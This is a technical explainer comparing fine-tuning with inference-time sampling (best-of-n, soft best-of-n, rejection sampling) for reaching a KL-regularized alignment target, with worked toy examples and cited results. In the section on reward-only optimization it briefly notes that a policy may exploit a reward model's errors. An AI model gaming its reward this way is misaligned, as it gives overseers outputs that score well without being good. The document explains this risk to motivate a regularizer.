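# Inference-time sampling versus fine-tuning as ways to reach an alignment target

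## What is the alignment target, and what are the two ways to reach it?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) over a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers become more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. Researchers call this adjustment alignment, and there are two ways to do it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until an ordinary answer is likely to be good. Inference-time sampling keeps the weights fixed and, for each user request, generates several answers (or beginnings of answers), scores them, and uses the scores to choose which to keep.

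Comparing fine-tuning with inference-time sampling requires a standard that does not depend on either method. The usual standard is a probability distribution over answers, built from the original model and a score. Each method succeeds to the extent that its answers follow this distribution, whether they come from the fine-tuned model or are the samples left after selection.

### Base model, reward and divergence

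The base model, written p0, is the language model just before the alignment step in question. For a given prompt, it assigns a probability p0(y) to every possible response y. The network outputs probabilities only for the next token, but multiplying these along a text gives a distribution over whole texts, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. For example, a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the base model has often already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

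The reward r(y) is a score for a whole response y. It may come from a program that checks the response, such as unit tests for code, or from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) uses the standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a person prefers y to y′ with probability exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))), so a response whose reward is one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

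The last ingredient is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. It is the average, over responses drawn from p, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when p and q are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes its value, so the order always matters.

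### From an objective to a distribution

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known recipe for aligning a language model by fine-tuning, starts from an objective. Let π stand for any candidate distribution over responses; the literature calls it a policy. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π || p0).

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model p0, scaled by a positive number β called the temperature. A larger β keeps the policy closer to p0 and gives reward less relative weight.

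The best policy has a closed form, which a few lines of algebra make visible. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, set out the steps. First write both terms as one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / p0(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = β Σ π(y) log( p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y) ).

The numerator p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) is the base probability after reweighting by the reward. These numbers do not add up to one. Let Z be their sum, the normalizing constant, and let p*(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting Z p*(y) for the numerator gives

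J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || p*).

Because Z does not depend on π, maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π || p*). That divergence is zero only when π equals p*, so the unique best policy is p*, the target distribution.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities add up to one. At the optimum, the quantity r(y) − β log(π(y)/p0(y)) must be equal for every response. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from a response where it is low to one where it is high would raise J. Solving for π(y) gives the formula's exponential term, exp(r(y)/β). The result requires β to be positive and Z to be finite, and the target can put probability only on responses that already have some under the base model.

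A toy case with four possible responses, A to D, shows the formula at work. The base model usually gives A or B and produces the best response, D, once in a hundred draws. With β = 1:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.228 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.253 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | 0.546 | 0.208 |

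The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 2.63, and dividing each entry by Z gives the target distribution. D is about twenty times as likely under the target as under the base, but it is still the least likely of the four because its base probability was so low. KL(target || base) is 0.68 nats, and KL(base || target) is 0.45 nats.

A Bradley–Terry reward is determined only up to an additive constant, but this doesn't affect the target, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. The scale of the reward does matter, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. At β = 4 the target is close to the base model, with probabilities of about 0.52, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.02. At β = 0.5 it gives D a probability of 0.79. The target is therefore defined only once both the reward and β are fixed.

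Any other policy can now be scored against this one. In the next table the policy comes first in both divergences.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL to base | Objective J | KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.520 | 0 | 0.520 | 0.446 |
| Target | 1.648 | 0.683 | 0.966 | 0 |
| Always B | 1.000 | 1.204 | −0.204 | 1.170 |
| Always D | 4.000 | 4.605 | −0.605 | 1.571 |

In every row the last two columns add up to log Z, which is 0.966. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) generalizes this to tasks with many steps, where a policy's shortfall from the best achievable objective is β times its KL divergence to the optimal policy. A shortfall of 0.1 therefore means a divergence of 0.1 nats when β is 1, but 1 nat when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a fine-tuned model can come very close to the best objective value and still produce a distribution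 of answers noticeably different from the optimal policy's.

### Reward alone has a different optimum

Without the KL term, the optimum is the policy with the highest expected reward, which in the toy case always answers D. Its expected reward is 4, compared with 1.65 for the target. Under the regularized objective, this policy scores the lowest in the table, below the base model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration, since a learner that tried every response equally often would reach the same result. They also distinguish it from a faulty reward, since all the probability goes to D even if D truly is the best answer.

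Losing the spread of outputs may not matter for some tasks. Someone who wants one correct proof has little use for a range of proofs, and Korbak and colleagues grant that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation or summarization. They reply that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that procedures that use the whole distribution, such as voting among many sampled answers, often beat the single most likely output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a more practical reason for the KL penalty: a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. On that argument, how strong the penalty should be depends on how far one trusts the reward.

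A sampler aimed at p* and a training run aimed at maximum reward will produce different results even if both work perfectly, because their targets differ. That difference is not evidence about sampling or fine-tuning as such. In real training runs, the target is often unclear. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that practitioners do not always include an explicit KL penalty. They still defend the regularized formula as a model of such runs, because training starts at the base model and rarely continues to convergence. That seems fair as an approximation, but stopping early does not specify the β needed to define the target.

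Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has been given a correct answer, also has a different target from p*. Under p*, two responses with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the base model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues prove that the optimum of self-distillation instead multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends on how much likelier the response becomes once the copy has been given the correct answer. Among equally correct responses, common ones can gain probability at the expense of rare ones, even at the exact optimum and with a KL penalty.

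### Yes-or-no targets

Some requirements are either met or not, such as Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise talk as before. Let b(y) be 1 if the response y is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The target is then p0(y) b(y) / Z, where Z is now the probability that a response from the base model is acceptable. Unacceptable responses get probability zero, and the rest keep their relative probabilities.

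Suppose only C and D pass in the toy case. Then Z is 0.10, and the target gives C probability 0.9 and D probability 0.1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this distribution the filtered model and proves that it has the smallest KL(π || p0) of all policies that never fail. Here that minimum is 2.30 nats. An even split between C and D also passes every time, but its KL is 2.81 nats, and always answering D has a KL of 4.61 nats. All three policies have a 100% pass rate, so maximizing the pass rate does not favor any one of them.

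*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that if the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the graded target p* approaches the yes-or-no target, the filtered model, as β shrinks toward zero. In the toy case, this reward gives a target that still fails 77% of the time at β = 1, but only about 0.04% of the time at β = 0.1. When β is exactly zero, the objective becomes the pass rate, so every mixture of C and D is optimal, not only the filtered model.

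### The Bayesian reading

The formula for p* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of evidence by multiplying a prior by a factor for how well each possibility fits the evidence, then dividing by a constant. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence about what people want, and the target is the posterior, the distribution after the update.

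Their appendix makes this precise for β = 1 by defining a yes-or-no event, "optimal", which a response y satisfies with probability exp(r(y)). The reward must therefore never exceed zero, which can be ensured by subtracting a constant from every reward, since the constant cancels when the target is normalized. Subtracting 4 from each reward in the toy case gives A to D probabilities of 0.018, 0.050, 0.135 and 1 of being optimal. A random response from the base model is then optimal with probability 0.048, and using Bayes' rule to condition on the response being optimal gives exactly the target in the table.

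The word "evidence" is used loosely here, since nobody has observed the event in question and the exponential form is a convention. Fan more cautiously describes a generalized Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood. The Bayesian reading does not show that p* is the distribution people ought to want, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers little guidance on settings such as hyperparameters.

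A technical limit also arises when an agent acts in an environment with some randomness, for example by browsing websites or running programs. There, the exact posterior over whole histories also makes lucky events more likely, as though the agent had caused the good outcomes. Liu describes this posterior as risk-seeking and contrasts it with the best policy under the environment's true odds. The two coincide when the environment is deterministic, as it is for a single written answer, where each step only appends a token.

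Korbak and colleagues use this reading to separate modeling (choosing the distribution one wants) from inference (producing samples from it), which is its main benefit. There are therefore two kinds of failure. The target can be wrong. If the reward model gave D a reward of 4 by mistake, a method that samples exactly from the target will still return D about one time in five. The approximation can also be poor. A fine-tuned model that always answers B misses the target by 1.17 nats, even if the target is good. Better optimization or more samples can improve a poor approximation, but if the target is wrong, they only make the method reproduce its errors more closely.

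Korbak and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that RLHF works because it minimizes a divergence rather than because it is reinforcement learning. They argue that maximizing reward without minimizing a divergence leads to degenerate models, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) develops this into the thesis that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. For the regularized objective, the two descriptions are of the same problem, so the algebra above doesn't show which is more fundamental. Distribution matching is the more practical description here because it also applies to samplers.

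### Training and sampling as two kinds of inference

Statisticians have long used two kinds of methods for distributions that they can write down but not easily sample from. Variational inference searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to the target, usually measured by KL divergence. Monte Carlo methods draw samples from a distribution that is easier to sample from, then correct them to match the target. Korbak and colleagues classify KL-regularized fine-tuning as variational inference, and decoding-time methods, which change how a system generates text from a fixed model, as Monte Carlo methods.

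In fine-tuning, the family consists of all the distributions that the network can express by changing its weights. The target may lie outside this family. An exact token-by-token version of p* would need, at every point in a response, the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, observe that this average is as intractable as Z. The network therefore has to learn an approximation across all prompts at once. They describe this as amortization, meaning that the search is done during training so that a single draw may be enough afterwards.

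Inference-time sampling draws candidates from a proposal distribution, usually the base model p0, and uses importance weights to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target. Each sample's weight is the ratio of the unnormalized target to the proposal at that sample. When the proposal is p0, the base probability cancels and the weight is exp(r(y)/β).

In the toy case, a hundred draws from the base model contain on average 60 As, 30 Bs, 9 Cs and one D. Each A has weight 1, each B 2.72, each C 7.39 and the D 54.6, so the groups' total weights are 60, 81.5, 66.5 and 54.6. Dividing each total by their sum gives the target probabilities. Picking one of the draws at random, with probability proportional to its weight, therefore gives approximately a draw from p*. Jiao and colleagues call this soft best-of-n and prove that, for bounded rewards, its output distribution converges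 to the target as the number of draws grows. Ordinary best-of-n, which always returns the top-scoring draw, follows a different distribution.

Neither route requires computing Z. In the training objective, Z is an additive constant that does not affect the optimum, and in sampling it cancels when each weight is divided by the total. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, while reweighting samples from the base model requires only the text of the responses and their rewards. Hwang and colleagues therefore use reweighting to steer models they can access only through a company's interface.

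The importance weight also connects the two routes, since a fine-tuned model can serve as the proposal. Each response y drawn from the model then has weight p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y), and Dai and Du point out that these weights all equal Z if fine-tuning has reached the target exactly. Unequal weights are therefore a sign that training has not reached p*, but equal weights are weak evidence that it has if the model never produces some of the responses that are likely under the target.

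## Does best-of-n give the same distribution as KL-regularized training?

Best-of-n and KL-regularized training generally give different distributions, even if training reaches its optimum exactly. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n draws from the base model, while KL-regularized training aims at the target distribution p*. The two distributions are the same for some special rewards. They often have similar average reward at a given KL divergence from the base model, but different distributions can also meet that weaker condition.

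### The distribution depends only on ranks

Suppose that no two responses have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores at or below y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly below y. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score at or below y and at least one of them is y itself. Since the draws are independent, the probability of this is

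π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

a formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take as the starting point of their analysis.

In the toy case, F is 0.60 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.99 for C and 1 for D. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.130. It returns B with probability 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.527, and the probabilities for C and D are calculated the same way. The next table compares best-of-n with the target at several temperatures. The last column is KL(policy || base).

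| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.130 | 0.527 | 0.304 | 0.039 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Target, β = 1.25 | 0.306 | 0.341 | 0.228 | 0.125 | 1.30 | 0.37 |
| Target, β = 1.1 | 0.263 | 0.327 | 0.243 | 0.167 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.228 | 0.310 | 0.253 | 0.208 | 1.65 | 0.68 |
| Best-of-23 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.705 | 0.206 | 2.32 | 1.97 |

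Best-of-4 has about the same reward as the target at β = 1.25, but its KL divergence from the base model is 0.52 nats, compared with 0.37 for the target. At β = 1.1, the target's divergence is also 0.52 nats, and its reward is 1.48. This target puts twice as much probability on A as best-of-4 does, and about four times as much on D.

The distributions differ because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, while the target also uses their size. If D's reward rose from 4 to 8, the target at β = 1 would give D a probability of 0.93 instead of 0.21. Best-of-4 would still return D 3.9% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of four draws is D.

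No single n reproduces the target. Matching A's probability under the target at β = 1 requires an n of about 3, but matching D's requires n = 23. At n = 23, A's probability has fallen to about eight in a million and C's is 70%.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Many papers report the divergence KL(π_n || p0) as log n − (n−1)/n. To see where this comes from, arrange all responses from lowest to highest reward along the interval from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its base probability. A draw from the base model is then a uniformly random point u, and best-of-n picks the largest of n such points. That largest point lies below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is n uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from the uniform density is

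∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n−1) E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n under this density.

This calculation treats every point as a separate outcome, but all the points in one stretch stand for the same response. Best-of-n favours the right-hand end of each stretch, and the formula counts that shift as divergence even though it doesn't affect which response is returned. Beirami and colleagues prove that ignoring position within a stretch cannot raise the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound, not an equality as earlier papers stated. For best-of-4 in the toy case, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true value is 0.52.

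The formula's error can grow without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues' simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can return the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 nats. In general, the true divergence levels off at log(1/p0(y)) for the top response y, which is 4.61 nats in the toy case. For a model with L equally likely outputs, it levels off when n is around L.

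The formula is accurate when two draws from the base model are rarely identical. Beirami and colleagues bound its error by 2n(n−1) times the probability that two draws match. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.02 nats. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. With Google's Gemma 9B model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n around 20. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that also uses the base probability of the returned response, treating that response as one block at the top of the ranking and everything below it as continuous. The estimator closely followed the true divergence in their numerical examples, but its value varies a lot when the top response is rare enough that it may not appear among the draws.

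Researchers usually compare alignment methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence from the base model. A plot that uses the formula can overstate best-of-n's divergence but not understate it, so the true curve for best-of-n is at least as good as the published one.

### Win rate

The win rate is the probability that a policy's response scores higher than a fresh draw from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. For continuous rewards, where ties have probability zero, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1). The comparison involves n+1 independent draws from the base model, the n that best-of-n chooses from and the fresh draw. Each is equally likely to score highest, so the fresh draw wins with probability 1/(n+1).

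Ties lower the win rate below n/(n+1), which Beirami and colleagues prove is an upper bound in general. In the toy case, best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.76 rather than 0.80. With the two-output model, the win rate never exceeds 0.75, because half of the opponent's draws are already the better output.

In the toy case, the target at β = 1.1 has the same KL divergence as best-of-4 but a lower win rate, only 0.72, and a higher expected reward, 1.48 against 1.29. Win rate, like best-of-n, depends only on how rewards rank, so a reward of 4 counts no more than any other reward above C's.

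### The optimum for a different reward

Best-of-n exactly solves the KL-regularized problem, but with a different reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) derive this reward in *BOND*, a paper about training a model to imitate best-of-n. Its main part is log F(y), the log of the fraction of draws from the base model that score no higher than y. A second part corrects for repeated draws of the same response. The matching temperature is β = 1/(n−1), so a larger n means a weaker KL penalty.

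For best-of-4 in the toy case, β is 1/3 and the substitute rewards for A to D are −0.51, 0.19, 0.41 and 0.46, in place of the original 0, 1, 2 and 4. The substitution reduces D's advantage over C from 2 points to 0.05, while A remains far below the rest. Sessa and colleagues say the substitute reward discourages bad responses more strongly than it encourages good ones, and they conjecture that this makes it harder to exploit than a raw reward.

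Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, likewise find that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to RLHF after an order-preserving change of the reward. They also say it gives the best possible trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, which is very nearly but not exactly right. A policy's win rate is the average rank of its responses on a 0-to-1 scale, so the policy with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence reweights the base model by an exponential of the rank, whereas best-of-n reweights it by a power of the rank. With continuous rewards, best-of-4 reaches an 80% win rate at a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, while the optimal policy reaches the same win rate at 0.617 nats.

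These results make best-of-n a principled choice when the goal is to win comparisons, but not a sampler for p* under the original reward. A developer who trains with the raw reward and samples with best-of-n is optimizing two different objectives, unless the reward has the right shape.

### Rewards for which the match is exact

With a yes-or-no reward, every n has a β at which best-of-n and the target p* are the same distribution. Suppose r is 1 for responses that pass and 0 for those that fail, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. Best-of-n then returns a passing response if any of the n draws passes, and a failing one otherwise. Within each group, responses keep their relative probabilities from the base model. The same is true of p*, so the two distributions can differ only in the total probability of passing, and some β makes that equal. If only C and D pass, best-of-4 passes with probability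 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, and it equals the target at β ≈ 0.64.

With continuous rewards, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find exactly one family that works. Best-of-n multiplies the base density by n F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ and the target multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β)/Z. For the two factors to agree everywhere, the probability that a base draw scores at or below a value l must be

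exp( (l − b) / (β(n−1)) ) for l up to a maximum reward b.

Under such a distribution, rewards are most common just below the upper bound b and become exponentially rarer further down. If the base model has d equally likely outputs with rewards distributed this way, best-of-n no longer matches the target exactly, but the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

This may help explain a numerical result in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) generated random base models and random rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, and KL(best-of-n || target) stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. They define the reward as the log of a random probability distribution, and one common way to make such a distribution is to normalize uniform random numbers. The logs of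 uniform numbers have exactly the exponential shape above. If the experiment used that method, its rewards were close to the most favourable case, and real reward models could give larger divergences.

### Similar reward at the same KL divergence

Much of the argument for near-equivalence rests on average reward. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy at KL divergence K from the base model can raise the expected reward by more than σ√(2K). Mroueh and Nitsure show in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that a bound of this square-root form holds whenever the base model's rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

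The proof is short. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard inequality to show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then choose the t that makes this smallest. The target attains the bound exactly when rewards are normal, since reweighting by exp(r/β) shifts the whole bell curve up by σ²/β at a cost of σ²/(2β²) nats. Best-of-n gets close to it:

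| n | Gain from best-of-n | Largest gain at the same KL | KL(best-of-n \|\| target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 0.67 |

As n grows, best-of-n's share of the possible gain rises from 91% to 94%, but its distribution moves further from the target's. The target keeps the width of the original bell curve, while best-of-1,000 produces a curve about a third as wide around nearly the same mean. Someone who looked only at average reward would wrongly conclude that the methods were converging.

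*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes a related point about the earlier literature.

That 2025 paper, which studies a smoothed version of best-of-n, notes that results relating reward to KL divergence from the base model are not enough to determine how far best-of-n is from the target.

Yang and colleagues relate a policy's KL divergence to the target to its gap in expected reward. Their result follows from the rule that a policy's shortfall in the objective J is β times that divergence. If the policy and the target are equally far from the base model, their KL penalties cancel, so the shortfall equals the reward gap. If the policy is closer to the base model than the target is, the reward gap divided by β is an upper bound on the divergence. For best-of-4 and the target at β = 1.1, the reward gap of 0.19 gives a divergence of about 0.17 nats. This result needs no assumptions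 about how the model generates text.

Two distributions can differ visibly even when the divergence between them is small. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows a total variation distance of up to 0.1, where total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three outputs in which the policies look very different when plotted as distributions, although their curves of win rate against KL divergence almost coincide.

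Experiments with real reward models have mostly tested whether the two methods reach similar rewards. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied both best-of-n and the target's exponential weights to the same responses. For both methods, the highest true reward reached grew roughly with the square root of the log of the number of comparisons. With noiseless comparisons and the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for exponential weighting. With noiseless comparisons and the largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. The two methods evidently respond to additional preference data in the same way. However, the experiment did not train a policy, and a shared growth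 curve for average reward does not show whether the methods return the same responses. How well either method works in practice also depends on the reward model, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress for best-of-n in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

### Equivalence for very long responses

The strongest theoretical claim of equivalence applies in the limit of long responses. For responses of m tokens, Yang and colleagues make the simplifying assumptions that the base model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of rewards for each token. They set n = exp(mδ), so the number of draws grows exponentially with length, and compare best-of-n with the target whose divergence from the base model is mδ. They prove that KL(best-of-n || target) / m goes to zero as m grows.

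This result follows from how often each token appears. A sample of exp(mδ) random texts should contain almost any mix of token frequencies whose divergence from the base model's mix is below δ per token, and almost none beyond that. Best-of-n picks the mix with the highest reward. Typical texts from the target have the same mix, so the two methods earn the same reward per token in the limit. Because of the link between reward and divergence, their distributions also become close.

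Best-of-n can match the target's token frequencies and still give a different distribution over whole responses. Under these assumptions, the target draws its tokens independently, but best-of-n does not. In an example with two-token responses and n = 2, Yang and colleagues calculate that best-of-n puts the most rewarding token in any given position 33% of the time. If the tokens were independent, both would be the most rewarding one 11% of the time, but with best-of-n this happens 8% of the time.

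In real language models, each token depends on the earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the theorem to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring stretches of text. A penalty for repetition fits this description, but a reward for the correctness of a whole proof generally doesn't, because one wrong step can invalidate the proof. Under these conditions, the divergence per token again goes to zero.

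Because this result divides the divergence by m, the two distributions can still differ substantially over whole responses. Suppose responses have 100 tokens, each token is good or bad with equal probability, and the reward is the number of good tokens. A target that gives each token a 75% chance of being good has a divergence of 0.131 nats per token from the base model, so the matching n is exp(13.1), or about 480,000. The best of 480,000 draws has between 71 and 76 good tokens 99% of the time. A draw from the target falls in that range only 48% of the time, since its number of good tokens varies much more. The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.97 nats, or less than 0.01 per token, but their total variation distance is 0.59.

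Longer responses make the mismatch worse. The spread of the target's total reward grows with the square root of m, while the spread for best-of-n stays about the same, so the divergence over the whole response grows roughly as half the log of m. The divergence per token still goes to zero because m grows faster than log m. The theorems therefore establish that the two methods have the same exponential rate, but not that they give whole responses the same probabilities.

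The required number of draws is also far larger than in ordinary use. Keeping δ at 0.131 nats per token for a 500-token response would take about 10²⁸ draws. With 1,000 draws, δ is only 0.014. Both distributions are then so close to the base model per token that their per-token closeness to each other is little evidence that they are the same.

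## When do accept-or-reject methods sample the target exactly?

Best-of-n does not sample the target p* exactly because it selects draws by rank. Rejection sampling, which John von Neumann published in 1951, tests each draw separately and accepts it with a probability that depends on its reward. The accepted draws follow p* exactly, provided we know a finite upper bound on how many times more likely any response is under the target than under the proposal. The number of draws needed is random and often very large.

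### Von Neumann's method

Let q be the proposal, and let M be an upper bound on the ratio p*(y)/q(y) over all responses y. The sampler draws a response y from q and accepts it with probability p*(y)/(M q(y)). If it rejects y, it draws again.

A single draw produces y and passes the test with probability

q(y) × p*(y) / (M q(y)) = p*(y) / M.

Summing p*(y)/M over all responses gives 1/M, the chance that a draw is accepted. Among accepted draws, y therefore has probability (p*(y)/M) / (1/M) = p*(y), so the method is exact. Since the draws are independent, the first acceptance takes M draws on average. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, add that the chance of no acceptance in n draws is at most exp(−n/M).

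When the proposal is the base model, the ratio is exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is largest for the response with the highest reward, r_max. Dividing by this largest ratio cancels Z, and the acceptance probability becomes exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). In the toy case with β = 1:

| Response | Target / base | Acceptance probability | Accepted per 1,000 draws | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.018 | 11.0 | 0.228 |
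| B | 1.04 | 0.050 | 14.9 | 0.310 |
| C | 2.81 | 0.135 | 12.2 | 0.253 |
| D | 20.8 | 1 | 10.0 | 0.208 |

The rare response D sets M at 20.8. If the base model never produced D, M would be about 3.5. In the Bayesian reading, a response's acceptance probability is the probability that it is "optimal", so rejection sampling literally performs the Bayesian update on that event.

If we knew only that rewards never exceed 6, we would have to use 6 in place of r_max, which multiplies the average number of draws by e², to about 154. M also depends on the temperature, and is 2.3 at β = 4 and 79 at β = 0.5.

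Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, cite a proof by Goc and Flamich that, under mild conditions, any exact sampler that examines independent draws and returns one of them needs at least M draws on average, however cleverly it chooses. In the toy case, a sampler that examines 15 draws on average sees an average of 0.15 Ds, so it cannot return D 20.8% of the time.

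Papers on language models sometimes also call best-of-n "rejection sampling", but the two procedures give different results. Best-of-21 makes about as many draws as rejection sampling does on average here, yet it almost never returns A. Rejection sampling returns A 23% of the time, because a low-reward draw can pass the test before a better one is drawn. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n that picks n at random each time and comes close to p* when rewards are uniformly distributed.

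### Drawing until a response passes

For a yes-or-no constraint, the ratio of target to base probability is 1/Z for every acceptable response and zero for the rest. M is then 1/Z, so the acceptance probability is one for acceptable responses and zero for the others. Rejection sampling therefore means drawing until a response passes. In the toy case, this takes ten draws on average if only C and D are acceptable.

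Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, point out that KL(target || base) equals −log Z here, so the expected number of draws is the exponential of the divergence. They derive this for single tokens, but the same algebra applies to whole responses. The result does not carry over to graded rewards. For the toy target at β = 1, the divergence is 0.68 nats and its exponential is about 2, but M is 20.8 because it depends on the single largest ratio, while the divergence averages over responses.

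Accept-or-reject methods can have to discard almost every sample to meet even a simple constraint. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) required texts from GPT-2, a small early language model, to contain the word "Wikileaks". About one text in 10,000 did. The usual shortcut is to block, at each step, any token that would break the rule. Every response then passes, but the responses no longer follow the target distribution, because the model can produce beginnings that have only unlikely endings. For example, under a rule against words longer than five letters, it may write "mortg" and then have no natural way to continue.

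*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs fewer draws without this distortion. It applies when a program can tell from a partial response whether any valid ending remains. In the paper's example, the model should write sums of zeros and ones but produces "0++". Older adaptive methods rule out that beginning in later draws, which lowers the chance of another rejection by 0.09. This method also rules out every other token that the grammar forbids at each step of the failed draw, which lowers it by 0.63. The sampler removes only responses that would fail anyway and rescales the rest by a common factor, so the valid ones keep their relative probabilities.

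With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collecting 100 valid molecule descriptions took an average of 183 samples, compared with 793 for plain rejection sampling. The reduction is smaller when failed samples don't share a beginning. If the rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failure eliminates only one of a vast number of 19-token openings. In one test with database scripts, no exact method collected 100 valid samples from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

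### When the bound is unknown or infinite

A learned reward model often has no known maximum score. The highest reward seen so far is a poor estimate of it, because the highest-scoring responses may be too rare to have appeared. If the assumed maximum is too low, some responses would need an acceptance probability above one, so the sampler returns them less often than it should.

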